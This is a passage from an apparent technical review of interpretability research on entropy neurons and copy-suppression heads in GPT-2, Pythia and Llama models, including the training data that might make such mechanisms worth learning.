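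The effect was smaller in natural text. Using 1,000 web passages that each contained the same six-token sequence twice, Stolfo and colleagues found that capping neuron 11.2378 lowered the entropy by at most 20%. Their artificial passages repeat perfectly for 100 tokens, so copying is always right and giving probability to other tokens mostly adds loss. Natural repetition can break off at any point. For example, a text that mentions "Mr. Smith" may later follow "Mr." with a different name. Another entropy neuron, 11.2870, was most active during the first few tokens of a long repetition, when there is the least evidence that it will continue.

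The researchers then tested whether induction heads cause this activity. They switched off a head by making it attend only to the first token of the sequence, as many heads do when inactive. Switching off the strongest induction head reduced the average activation of neuron 11.2378 from about 9 to about 4. The next two induction heads made little difference on their own, but switching off all three brought the activation close to its level during the first copy. Switching off randomly chosen heads had little effect.

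The neuron seems to respond mainly to repetition, whatever the repeated token is. When Stolfo and colleagues replaced the strongest head's output with its average over the second copies, which discards information about the particular token, the activation fell only from about 9 to about 8. But putting the same average into the first copy hardly raised the activation, so the neuron must also depend on some other signal. The induction heads probably influence most of the entropy neurons through later heads and MLPs.

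Induction heads help drive the entropy neuron in the trained model, but the neuron might have formed for another reason. A model trained on a synthetic language without copying could therefore still develop entropy neurons.

### When the context contradicts the model

*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini et al., 2025) tested whether entropy neurons also limit copying when the context is false. The prompts made a false statement and then repeated its beginning, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model could answer from the context (Italy), from its weights (France) or with something else.

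Replacing the entropy neurons' activations with their averages in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B, Phi-1.5, Mistral 7B and Llama-3-8B changed the type of answer for only 0.1% to 1.0% of prompts. In GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Llama-3-8B, this effect still ranked in about the top 2% compared with 100 random sets of other neurons. The evidence was weaker for Pythia (about the top 8%) and Mistral (about the top 9%).

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context. In Llama-3-8B, ablating these neurons switched 6.2% of the answers that had matched neither the context nor the model's learned facts to the context's answer, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. But it switched only 0.5% of the answers that had come from learned facts, fewer than the 0.9% for random neurons. In Mistral, it switched none of the unmatched answers and 2.2% of those from learned facts. These results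 provide little evidence of a general mechanism that favours learned facts over copied ones.

The experiment is also poorly suited to detecting the main effect of entropy neurons, which is to divide all the logits by the same number. The models always chose their most likely token, and this division never changes which token that is. A neuron that did nothing else would not change any answer, so the observed changes must come from imperfections, such as the neurons' small direct effects on the logits. Measuring the probability of the copied answer would be a better test.

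In GPT-2, replacing each neuron's activation with its most common value instead of its average changed the type of answer for 93.8% of prompts.

The study found that long output vectors are not universal. In Llama-3-8B, neurons with low logit variance and a large share of their output in the null space had smaller output weights than other neurons. A neuron can presumably make up for smaller weights with larger activations.

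### Which data would make an entropy neuron useful?

Rescaling the logits is useful when contexts share the same ranking of tokens but require different levels of confidence. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the more likely one comes next 95% of the time in half of the contexts and 75% of the time in the other half. If a model always gives it 85%, the average loss is 0.42. If the model adjusts its confidence to the context, the loss falls to 0.38. The ranking is the same in both cases, but the gap between the two logits should be 2.9 in the first and 1.1 in the second.

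If every context were equally uncertain, the model could build the right level of confidence into its ordinary weights. Varying uncertainty alone does not make a separate way to adjust confidence necessary. If the probabilities depend only on the previous token, the model can store a set of logits for each possible previous token, with large gaps between logits where the next token is predictable and small gaps where it is not.

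An entropy neuron is more useful when confidence varies independently of the ranking of tokens. Suppose a language has 1,000 different rankings, each of which can occur in a reliable or an unreliable context, and a separate cue shows which. Storing every combination would take 2,000 sets of logits. With an entropy neuron that responds to the cue, the model needs only 1,000 sets, because the neuron can rescale any of them. Repetition in natural text has this structure, since almost any token can be copied and the length of the repeated passage helps predict how reliable the copy will be.

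This argument is a derivation, and no published experiment seems to have tested it on a synthetic language. It explains why entropy neurons would be useful when aleatoric uncertainty varies, but it doesn't show that training would produce them.

Epistemic uncertainty can create the same incentive, because a model should be less confident in contexts it has rarely seen. But the training loss penalises overconfidence only if the model is wrong during training. A model that sees the same small dataset many times can memorise it, and then more confidence lowers the training loss even if the model would be wrong on new examples. For epistemic uncertainty to matter, an experimenter should therefore keep generating new data.

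### Why modular addition offers no such incentive

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. The model trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 passes. It soon memorised these pairs, but it did not learn to add the others until after about 10,000 passes.

During the first stage, hedging would have reduced the model's loss on unseen pairs. But training did not include those pairs, so once the model had memorised the training data, its epistemic uncertainty created no training pressure to hedge.

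By the end, the average loss on the unseen pairs was 0.00000024, so the model typically gave the right answer a probability of about 99.99998%. If all the wrong answers had equal logits, the right answer's logit would be about 20 higher. Halving the logits would raise the loss to about 0.005, roughly 20,000 times as much. More confidence would still lower the loss on every pair, so the model could achieve it with larger weights and would not need a neuron that treats contexts differently.

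Nanda and colleagues left LayerNorm out of this model, so it could not have had working entropy neurons, whatever data it was trained on. The absence of entropy neurons in this model is therefore not evidence that they require natural text.

### What happens without LayerNorm

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested the role of LayerNorm directly in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They took trained GPT-2 models and replaced LayerNorm's divisor with a constant, one block at a time, while continuing to train the models so they could adapt. As a control, they gave other copies the same extra training but kept LayerNorm.

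The same three neurons were the strongest entropy neurons in every version of GPT-2 Medium, with or without LayerNorm. In each version, they had large weights and little direct effect on the logits. In the original model, replacing all three neurons' activations with their averages lowered the entropy by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the model without LayerNorm, the same replacement changed neither. Entropy neurons can therefore keep their characteristic weights when they no longer have an effect, so an experimenter needs an ablation to detect the difference.

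GPT-2 Medium also became overconfident without LayerNorm. The average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. The paper prints the first error as 0.0019, but this is apparently a misprint, since the confidence interval it gives is 0.018 to 0.020.

Losing the entropy neurons does not fully explain this. Baroni and colleagues disabled the top three in the GPT-2 Small control, which gave it the same entropy as the version without LayerNorm. The losses of the two models still differed by about 0.06, so removing LayerNorm must have had other effects.

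Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Medium left its loss on held-out web text only about 0.025 higher than the control's. The benefit of entropy neurons may therefore be small too, at least once a model has had time to adapt. If so, synthetic experiments may need long training before that benefit has a visible effect on the weights.

These models were first trained with LayerNorm, so they show what happens to existing entropy neurons, but not whether such neurons would form without it. A model that never had LayerNorm would gain nothing from writing into the null space. It could still learn to adjust its confidence in other ways, for example by producing smaller vectors in earlier layers when the context is uncertain.

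### Does dropout create the null space?

Dropout randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero during training. A model can become less sensitive to this by storing the same information in several places. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that this redundancy leaves the unembedding with directions it hardly uses, and that entropy neurons then use those directions.

They compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether training applied dropout to the residual stream. With dropout, the unembedding's singular values were generally smaller, especially the last ten or so. So a training setting changed the size of the effective null space while the data stayed the same. They did not report whether the dropout version also had more or stronger entropy neurons, so the last step of their explanation remains a hypothesis.

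Dropout does not seem to be necessary. GPT-2 used 10% dropout but Llama 2 used none (Hillier, Guertler and colleagues, 2024, *STLM Engineering Report*), yet about 80% of the effect passes through the final normalisation in both GPT-2 Small and Llama 2 7B. Large language models are now generally trained without dropout (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025, *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*).

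### A small vocabulary provides a null space for free

The unembedding has one row for each token and one column for each dimension of the residual stream. If there are fewer tokens than dimensions, some directions cannot affect any logit. The modular-addition model has 113 possible answers and a residual stream with 128 dimensions, so at least 15 directions have no effect on the logits, whatever the weights. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so there is typically one more direction that doesn't affect the prediction.

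GPT-2 Small has far more tokens than dimensions, so the shape of its unembedding matrix doesn't force it to have a null space. In a random matrix with V tokens and d dimensions, where V is larger than d, the ratio of the smallest singular value to the largest is roughly (√V − √d)/(√V + √d).

| Tokens | Dimensions | Directions that must have no effect | Smallest singular value relative to the largest, if random |
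|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 128 | 15 | 0 |
| 200 | 128 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 128 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 50,257 | 768 | 0 | 0.78 |

In a random matrix the size of GPT-2 Small's unembedding, the weakest direction would be about 78% as strong as the strongest. The near-zero strengths that Stolfo and colleagues found must therefore come from training. Finding a null space is informative because the vocabulary is large, but the vocabulary's size does not create it.

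A small vocabulary might make entropy neurons easier to learn. GPT-2 Small sets aside about a dozen directions that it could otherwise use to tell tokens apart, while a model with more dimensions than tokens has spare directions from the start. If such a model also had LayerNorm, and the uncertainty in its data varied in the right way, it could in principle develop entropy neurons with a vocabulary of only a hundred tokens.

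However, entropy neurons would be harder to identify from the weights of a model with a small vocabulary. With 113 tokens and 128 dimensions, a random output vector would already have about √(15/128), or 34%, of its length in the null space, compared with 13% under the definition used for GPT-2 Small. The ablation that holds LayerNorm's divisor fixed would therefore be a better main test for such a model.

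## What does a copy-suppression head do?

A copy-suppression head lowers the logits of tokens that the model is about to copy from the context. It can therefore change which token is most likely, unlike an entropy neuron, which rescales all the logits together. The best-studied example is L10H7, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, whose twelve layers are numbered from 0 to 11.

McDougall and colleagues describe its behaviour in three steps, here applied to "All's fair in love and":

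1. Earlier layers predict "love", which is already in the context.
2. At the last token, "and", L10H7 attends back to "love".
3. The head adds a vector to the residual stream that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war" and every other token.

### A predicted token, not a recent one

A rule that avoided recent words would also suppress "love" here. The two explanations make different predictions for sentences such as "John and Mary went out, and Mary gave a drink to", where the next word should be "John". This task is called indirect object identification. In GPT-2 Small, three attention heads called name movers copy "John" to the output. L10H7 then attends to "John" and lowers its logit, though not by enough to change the answer. A rule against recent words would mainly suppress "Mary", which appears twice and more recently.

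McDougall and colleagues also tested whether this attention depends on the prediction. They replaced the signal from the name movers to L10H7 and L11H10 (the model's other main copy-suppression head) with activations from sentences containing unrelated names. Both heads then attended about equally to "John" and the first "Mary", with a remaining attention gap of 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10.

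If a synthetic language never repeats a token within ten positions, a model could learn a head that lowers the logit of every recent token, whatever the earlier layers predict. This would not be a copy-suppression head, because copy suppression depends on what the earlier layers predict.

### What the weights show

A head's weights determine which tokens it attends to and what it then adds to the logits. McDougall and colleagues examined the two separately.

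To measure the head's effect on the logits, they calculated what L10H7 would add to them if it attended only to a single token, and repeated this for each of the 50,257 tokens. For 84.70% of tokens, the attended token's own logit was among the ten that the head suppressed most. If the head's effects were unrelated to the attended token, this would happen for about 0.02% of tokens. The head therefore suppresses almost any token it attends to. The main exceptions are function words such as "of", "that" and "their".

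The pattern also holds in real text. When L10H7 put more than 10% of its attention on a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed tokens 78.24% of the time.

One test of the head's attention used an artificial input that represented a confident prediction of a single token. This input was the token's row of the unembedding, because a residual stream that points in that direction gives the token a high logit. The test measured how strongly the head would attend to every token in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, the head attended most to the predicted token itself.

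GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so a head that attended to earlier copies of the current token might pass the same test. McDougall and colleagues therefore repeated the test with inputs that represented the current token instead of a predicted one. The median rank of the matching token fell from 1st to between 65th and 79th, depending on how they represented the current token. For head 0 in layer 3, which does attend to earlier copies of the current token, the median rank was 2nd for a current token and about 1,900th for a predicted one.

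These inputs are simpler than the ones the head receives in practice. When the researchers recalculated its attention in real text from the unembedding directions alone, they recovered only 25% of its effect on the predictions. Including related words and fitting two adjustments for each token raised this to 61%. L10H7 evidently uses another signal, which they could not identify. In the name task, that signal comes from the name movers that produce the prediction.

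### How much of the head's effect this explains

McDougall and colleagues then designed an ablation that removes everything L10H7 does except copy suppression. A head's output is a sum of vectors, one for each token in the context. They kept a token's vector only if the token was among the 5% of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the other vectors with averages. They then reduced each remaining vector to the part that directly lowers the logit of its own token. In the running example, this preserves the suppression of "love" and removes most of the head's other effects.

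They measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the model's normal ones. It was 23.1% as large as when they removed the head's direct effect entirely, so keeping only copy suppression preserved 76.9% of the effect. Restricting only which tokens the head could act on preserved 95.2%, and restricting only what it could do to them preserved 81.1%. In the 1% of positions where the head changed the predictions most, applying both restrictions preserved 88.1%.

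The result is weaker when measured by loss. The ablation preserved 82% of the head's net effect on the loss, but only 45% of the absolute change at each position. L10H7 raises the loss at almost as many positions as it lowers it, so errors in opposite directions can cancel in the net figure. In the 1% of positions with the largest changes in loss, the ablation preserved 73.3% of the absolute change. Copy suppression therefore describes the head well where it changes the loss most, but less well at the many positions where it has little effect.

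L10H7's score of 76.9% was the highest among heads in the last three layers, but the same kind of ablation preserved more than half of the effect for many of the others. A score of 50% would therefore not have been evidence of copy suppression.

They also checked individual cases. The 5% of positions where L10H7 helped most accounted for half of its total reduction in loss. In 80% of a sample from these positions, the same token met three conditions:

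- It was in the context and among the model's ten most likely tokens before the head acted.
- It was one of the two tokens that the head attended to most.
- It was among the ten tokens that the head suppressed most.

In one case, the head suppressed a second "Adobe" in a passage about easy-to-guess Adobe passwords.

L10H7 lowers the model's average loss only slightly. Removing its direct effect on the logits raised the loss by about 0.010, from roughly 3.03, and removing its effects through later components raised it by 0.0016. A copy-suppression head in a synthetic experiment could be just as hard to detect from the average loss.

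### Effect on confidence

Lowering one logit does not always make a prediction less confident. In the table, the logits start at 3 for "love", 2 for "war" and 0 for "peace", and a head lowers only the logit for "love".

| Reduction in the logit of "love" | "love" | "war" | "peace" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 26% | 4% | 1.03 bits |
| 1 | 47% | 47% | 6% | 1.28 bits |
| 2 | 24% | 67% | 9% | 1.20 bits |
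| 3 | 11% | 79% | 11% | 0.96 bits |

Weak suppression makes the model less certain, but strong suppression makes it confident in a different token. Differentiating the entropy shows that slightly lowering a token's logit raises the entropy if the token's probability is above e^−H, where H is the current entropy in nats, and reduces it if the probability is below that. When the entropy is 3 nats, the threshold is about 5%.

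McDougall and colleagues measured the entropy of GPT-2 Small's predictions with and without each head's direct contribution. Most heads lowered the entropy. L10H7 raised it and was the clearest outlier, as expected if it usually suppresses tokens that the model considers fairly likely. A suppressing head can also lower entropy, as the one in Urdshals and Urdshals' sorting model did.

McDougall and colleagues are inconsistent about how L10H7 affects calibration. They used a score that is 1 for a completely overconfident model and 0 for a perfectly calibrated one. In a figure caption, they write that L10H7 decreases overconfidence, but in the text they write that removing its direct effect moves the model from overconfident to under-confident. These claims can't both be right, because removing a head that decreases overconfidence should make the model more overconfident. The conflict is in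 both the 2023 preprint and the published 2024 version.

The entropy result supports the caption, so the text has probably reversed the two words, and removing the head moves the model from under-confident to overconfident.

### Related word forms

L10H7 often suppresses a different form of the word it attends to. After "prisons", for example, it can suppress "prison", and after "Wrap" it can suppress "wrapping". When the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed, but not the most suppressed, in 42% of cases. In 90% of these cases, the most suppressed token was a related form. McDougall and colleagues counted two tokens as related if they differed in capitalisation, pluralisation or a leading space, had the same root, or were fragments of the same word, such as "keley" and "Berkeley".

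Related tokens tend to have similar vectors, so some of this could be spillover from suppressing exact copies. But the average cosine similarity in these cases was only 0.52, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, and the researchers concluded that similarity did not fully explain the behaviour. The ablation keeps only the part of the output along the attended token's direction, so it probably discards some of this behaviour. A synthetic language whose tokens are all unrelated could lead a model to suppress only exact copies.

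### Suppressing correct copies

L10H7 suppresses copying even when copying is correct. In repeated random sequences, induction heads correctly predict the tokens of the second copy, but some heads lower those tokens' logits. McDougall and colleagues call this anti-induction, and suspected that it was copy suppression responding to the induction heads' predictions.

To test this, McDougall and colleagues scored heads in several families of models by how much they lowered the correct answer's logit in repeated random sequences and in the name task. Among heads with positive scores on both tasks, the scores were strongly correlated. In their 2023 preprint, they report that L10H7 ranked above every other head on both. The tasks have little in common except copying, so a shared mechanism is a natural explanation. However, some heads suppressed copying in web text but not in repeated random sequences,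 and others did the reverse.

*Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) tested GPT-2 Small on prompts containing false statements, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model gave the true answer 4.13% of the time, and removing heads L10H7 and L11H10 reduced this to 0.65%. This could suggest that the heads suppress falsehoods.

Campregher, Chen and colleagues separated the two explanations in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025). When they multiplied the two heads' attention to the false word by ten, GPT-2 Small answered 53% of the prompts correctly. When they replaced the false word with the true one, so that copying gave the right answer, the same change reduced correct answers to below 70%. The heads therefore suppress copied words whether they are true or false. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% when the researchers strengthened three of its heads,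 and its wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also".

The heads do not seem to supply the true answer. With the false word strongly suppressed, GPT-2 Small answered correctly 71% of the time when the answer was part of the subject's name, as in "Microsoft Office 2007", but only 23% of the time otherwise. Multiplying attention by ten takes the heads far outside their normal range, so these experiments show the direction of the heads' effect better than its usual size.

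### Apparent self-repair

Copy suppression can make later parts of a model compensate for an ablated one (the Hydra effect, or self-repair) without any mechanism that detects damage. Suppose the name movers raise the logit of "John" by 3 and the copy-suppression heads lower it by 1. Ablating the name movers leaves no prediction of "John" to suppress, so the logit falls by 2 instead of 3, and the copy-suppression heads appear to have repaired a third of the damage.

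McDougall and colleagues measured this in the name task by ablating the three name movers. They then calculated each later component's share of the total improvement in contributions to the gap between the two names' logits. L10H7 and L11H10 accounted for 39%. Some of the rest came from backup heads, which attend more to the right name and copy it when the name movers stop predicting it.

Copy-suppression heads can also compensate for one another. If L10H7 has already suppressed a token, L11H10 has less to respond to, so ablating L10H7 makes L11H10 suppress more. This interaction accounts for up to half of L10H7's effect on the loss through later components. Ablating one head at a time can therefore underestimate how much suppression a model performs.

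### How far the finding carries to other models

The only test on GPT-2 Medium is in the preprint, where McDougall and colleagues repeated the attention test on all of the model's heads. The two that stood out were among the three that worked most strongly against the right answer in the name task. The researchers also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which use separate matrices for reading and scoring tokens and were trained without dropout. Copy suppression therefore requires neither a shared matrix nor dropout.

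Dahiya and Blondin found one important suppressing head in each of three fully trained Pythia models. In the 160-million-parameter model, the logit of the right name was on average 3.79 above that of the repeated name, and replacing the head's output with its average reduced this gap by 2.66. Unlike L10H7, these heads suppress the wrong name, the one that appears twice. This is weaker evidence for copy suppression in the strict sense, because a head could attend to a repeated name and lower its logit without responding to a prediction.

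Two GPT-2 models from separate training runs both developed heads that suppress the repeated name, but the heads were in different positions. Anyone comparing random seeds should therefore look for the behaviour instead of checking the same head in each model.

The evidence is weaker in Llama models. In Llama-2 7B and 13B, McDougall and colleagues found heads that suppress copying in web text, but these heads had much smaller direct effects than the strongest heads in smaller models. They suggest that models with more heads spread the behaviour across them. In the name task, the Llama models had no clear division between heads that supported the right answer and heads that opposed it.

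Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* that certain heads in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-6.9B favour true answers by suppressing the copied falsehood. In Llama 3.1 8B, they strengthened the two heads that most favoured the truth and, separately, disabled the strongest copying head. These changes raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. The behaviour may be more widely distributed in this model, or their method of finding heads may work less well on it.

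Averages can also hide suppressing heads. In Pythia-6.9B, Campregher and colleagues found a head that promoted the copied word when the answer was a location but suppressed it when the answer was a language. Its average effect was close to zero, so a search based on the whole dataset would have missed it.

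## What kind of repetition would make copy suppression worth learning?

Copy-suppression heads seem wasteful, since the model could have copied less in the first place. McDougall and colleagues offer three theories of why training produces them. They also warn that how a head reduces loss in the finished model may not explain why it formed. For example, L10H7's suppression of related word forms may have developed later and for other reasons.

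### Overconfidence, naive copying or shared weights

Perhaps the heads form to reduce overconfidence, which the cross-entropy loss penalises heavily. L10H7 makes GPT-2 Small's predictions less certain, which fits this theory, but any head that makes likely tokens less likely would tend to do so, whatever its origin. The theory also doesn't explain why the correction comes from an attention head, which finds the tokens to suppress in the context, when an entropy neuron can reduce confidence in any token. If overconfidence is the cause, suppression in a synthetic language should depend on how confidently a model predicts a token, regardless of whether the prediction comes from copying or from information stored in the model's weights.

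The heads might instead correct naive copying. Most English words become more likely to appear once they have appeared, so early heads could learn the crude rule that words in the context will recur. Later heads would correct the cases where this rule fails, as in "All's fair in love and", where copying would wrongly predict "love". On this theory, a synthetic language in which earlier tokens carry no information about later ones should produce no suppressing heads, because models would never learn to copy. In other languages, suppression should develop along with copying or after it.

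The remaining theory is that suppressing heads form to cancel GPT-2's built-in tendency to predict the current token again. This tendency arises because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. Suppose the current token is A, with vector w_A, and no layer adds anything to the residual stream. Ignoring LayerNorm, the logit of any token B is then w_A · w_B. A's own logit is w_A · w_A, the squared length of its vector, which is usually larger than the other logits. If this theory is right, suppressing heads should appear in models trained on any synthetic language whose tokens rarely occur twice in a row, but only if those models share the matrix.

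The strongest suppressing heads that McDougall and colleagues found were in models that use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. But Pythia uses separate matrices and still formed weaker suppressing heads, so sharing is not necessary. L10H7's behaviour also fits this theory poorly. The theory explains why a head would suppress the current token, but in "All's fair in love and", the current token is "and" and the head suppresses "love".

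When McDougall and colleagues deleted the current token's original vector from GPT-2 Small's residual stream after the first MLP, the loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, so the vector matters little to the finished model. It may have done more harm early in training, when the heads formed. They suggest checking whether tokens attend to themselves in these heads at that stage. Until someone does, shared weights remain a possible confound, which an experimenter can avoid by using separate matrices.

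### Why function words don't settle the matter

McDougall and colleagues point out that all three theories can explain why L10H7 barely suppresses function words such as "of" and "the":

- Function words tend to have shorter vectors in GPT-2 Small's unembedding, which may make predictions of them less confident. There would then be less overconfidence to curb.
- Seeing "of" does not make another "of" more likely, so early heads have no reason to copy it.
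- A short vector has a small squared length, so the built-in tendency to repeat a function word is weak.

Function words' short unembedding vectors could produce the finding even if none of these theories is true. If a head adds a vector x to the residual stream, it changes a token's logit by the dot product of x and the token's unembedding vector. A shorter unembedding vector makes this change smaller, so a function word is less likely to be among the ten most suppressed tokens, which is how the researchers measured suppression.

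A sample of the 3,724 tokens that L10H7 did not clearly suppress contained few nouns and included words such as "plainly", "utterly" and "obtaining". These are much less common than "of", so high frequency cannot be the whole explanation. Names and topic words cluster most in text, so the shortage of nouns somewhat supports the naive-copying theory. A better test, which nobody appears to have run, would compare words that have the same frequency and vector length but differ in burstiness.

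### When the best strength of copying varies

Suppose one token in the context is a candidate for copying, and it comes next with probability r. If r is the same everywhere, the model should always give the token a probability of r. If a copier gives it more, training can correct this by weakening the copier, so a separate suppressor would add no benefit.

Suppose r is 0.6 in half of the contexts and 0.05 in the other half. A model that can't tell the halves apart does best with a fixed probability of 0.325, the average. Its uncertainty about whether the copy is right is h(0.325), or 0.91 bits, where h is the entropy of a yes-or-no event. If the model can tell the halves apart, its uncertainty falls to the average of h(0.6) and h(0.05), which is 0.63 bits. Telling them apart saves 0.28 bits per candidate token.

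The table shows how the saving depends on the difference between the halves when the average stays at 0.325.

| Reliability in one half | Reliability in the other half | Saving in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| 0.65 | 0 | 0.44 |

When the difference is small, the saving is roughly proportional to its square, so slight variation saves almost nothing. The cue that distinguishes the halves also has to be reliable. If it identifies the right half only 80% of the time, the saving in the main example falls from 0.28 to 0.09 bits.

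These reductions in loss are plausible for a real model. If 5% of all positions had a candidate like the one in the main example, the average loss would fall by about 0.010 nats per token. That is close to how much GPT-2 Small's loss rises when researchers remove L10H7's direct effect. The match depends on the chosen numbers, but it shows that a modest amount of variation could be enough to make copy suppression worth learning.

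The gradient of the loss with respect to the candidate's logit is, on average, the model's probability minus the true one. At the fixed probability of 0.325, this is −0.275 in the reliable half and +0.275 in the unreliable half. The two cancel for a copier that is equally active in both halves, so training doesn't change its strength. But training pushes a component that is more active in the unreliable half to lower the candidate's logit. Repetition therefore creates an incentive for suppression when its reliability varies with the context in a way that the model can predict.

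This account combines the overconfidence and naive-copying theories. A copier with one fixed strength is naive, and it is overconfident in half of the contexts and underconfident in the rest.

Şahin and colleagues changed the reliability of copying in roughly this way by leaving out the loss on repeated pairs of tokens. Completing an earlier pair was then always wrong, but other tokens from the context could still recur, so a model could use the earlier pairs to identify which tokens not to copy.

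The drop in copying can't be explained by the loss covering fewer positions. Şahin and colleagues trained another model in which they left the same number of randomly chosen positions out of the loss. After 5,000 steps, it continued repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for a normally trained model and 13.3% for the model that received no loss on repeated pairs.

### Why not just copy better?

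The calculation shows that a model should vary how strongly it copies, but not that a separate head should do this. The copying head could respond to the same cue by attending less to the candidate in unreliable contexts.

Models do learn this remedy. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) analysed how Pythia models solve the name task. S-inhibition heads send information that helps the name movers attend to the right name instead of the repeated one. Copy-suppression heads lower the repeated name's logit without using this information. *Detection Without Suppression*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports that S-inhibition heads eventually contribute 10.8 times as much as the name movers to the gap between the two names' logits. So better copying and later suppression can exist in the same model, and a synthetic language might produce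 only better copying.

One advantage of a later head is that it can respond to the combined effect of several copiers. Suppose a token starts with odds of 1 to 10, and each of two heads in the same layer can raise its logit by 2. If one head copies the token, the token's probability rises to 42%, but if both do, it rises to 85%. Heads in the same layer don't receive each other's output, so neither can reduce its copying when the other is active. A head in a later layer receives their combined output and can correct it.

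The later head may also have better information than the earlier copying head. In "All's fair in love and", the model should copy "love" less because the saying ends with "war", but an early head may copy "love" before the model has retrieved that ending.

Copiers also change during training. Tigges and colleagues found a head in Pythia 160M that started copying names after about 4 billion training tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, though the model could still do the task. If each copier had to learn when not to copy, a new one would have to learn it again. A head that responds to the predicted token can keep working no matter which head made the prediction.

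These are arguments for why a separate head could be useful, and no experiment has tested them by changing the data. The list-sorting model of Urdshals and Urdshals shows that predictable variation in reliability is not enough for a suppressing head to form. Each number in an unsorted list is the right one to copy only once, and the current number determines when. This is true for any distribution of gaps between the numbers, but the two-head model formed a suppressing head only for some distributions. For the others, its copying heads sorted the list by attending to the right numbers.

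### Copying comes first

According to the naive-copying theory, models learn to copy before they learn to suppress copying, or at the same time. Dahiya and Blondin tested this by tracking three Pythia models' performance on the name task during training. After 2,000 steps, or about 4 billion tokens, Pythia 160M preferred the right name to the repeated one in 32% of prompts, below the 50% expected from guessing. In nine other training runs with different random seeds, starting weights or data order, each run's lowest accuracy was 28% on average.

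The model still improved overall, as its loss on ordinary text fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. We would expect this if copying helps on average but is wrong in particular contexts that the model has not yet learned to treat differently.

To check that copying caused the errors, Dahiya and Blondin selected heads that favoured the repeated name and replaced their outputs with averages from prompts in which no name was repeated. In Pythia 160M, this shifted the logit difference between the names by 0.80 towards the right name. They also changed which name these heads read at the first mention of the repeated name. The heads then promoted the substituted name, which shows that they were copying whatever name they read.

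At step 2,000, the head that suppresses the repeated name in the finished model gave less than 1% of its attention to that name's second mention. By step 3,000 it gave 85%, and by the end of training 93%. Over the same period, its direct effect on the name's logit went from almost zero to strongly negative. The two larger models showed the same contrast between the lowest point and later training.

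Tigges and colleagues independently identified what appears to be the same head in Pythia 160M, head 9 in layer 8, as a copy-suppression head. They report that the model already strongly predicts both names before such heads act, and that the heads then lower the prediction for the more repeated name. This makes it more likely that the head responds to predictions and not just to repetition.

Their results on timing are less precise. Across Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, name movers formed after about 2 to 8 billion tokens, and copy-suppression heads formed on the same timescale but at different speeds and strengths. The checkpoints were about 2 billion tokens apart at this stage, so one kind of head could easily have formed first without the results clearly showing it. The strengths are also hard to interpret. The scale of the plot for Pythia 160M ends at about 0.006,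 although the researchers classified a head as suppressing only if it scored above 10%.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026) released *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, a new training run of the 160-million-parameter model with a checkpoint every 50 steps through most of this period. Accuracy was lowest at step 2,850, compared with step 2,000 in the original model. Their measurements of the suppressing head come from the original models, so measuring it in the new checkpoints could show more exactly when it starts to form.

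The sorting model also learned to copy before it learned to suppress copying. When Urdshals and Urdshals trained it on lists with small gaps, both heads began by copying overlapping ranges of numbers. One head's range then shrank until it disappeared, and the head started to suppress copying across all the numbers. They attribute this to weight decay, which shrinks a head that adds little to the model's performance. The head became too weak to handle any range alone, but it could still make small adjustments to the other head's output.

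A suppressing head can outlast the data that produced it. When Urdshals and Urdshals trained this model further on standard lists, the head remained, although a two-head model trained only on standard lists never forms one.

### What the order can and cannot decide

The timing fits the naive-copying theory, but it also fits the idea that the head forms to prevent near-certain predictions, because a model can't be overconfident in copied tokens until it has learned to copy them. The probabilities are evidence against this second idea. When Pythia 160M was at its worst, it gave the repeated name an average probability of only 2.4% and the right name 1.2%, so the suppressing head began to help with this task when the model was far from certain of the wrong name. The model may have been much more confident in other kinds of text, though.

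The order is also weak evidence against the shared-weights theory. Two GPT-2 models that share the matrix had a similar delay. At step 1,500, information about the repeated name was already harming their answers, but removing the heads that later suppress it changed almost nothing. If the heads had formed to cancel a tendency present from the start, they might have become active sooner. But the name task does not test whether a head suppresses the current token, so the heads may already have been doing that.

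It is also unclear why suppression takes longer. The model does not seem to lack the necessary information. *Detection Without Suppression* trained a simple classifier on Pythia 160M's internal vectors. The classifier could tell with 99% accuracy whether a name was repeated, while the model itself got only 41% of the prompts right. But the same kind of classifier reached about 89% on a model with random weights, so most of this information was available before any training.

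Dahiya and Blondin got stronger evidence by transplanting the suppressing head. They copied its weights from each finished model into the same head at the point in training where that model performed worst. This closed between 35% and 68% of the gap to the finished model's performance and raised accuracy to between 69% and 89%. The early models could already have benefited from a suppressing head, so they must just have needed more training to develop one.

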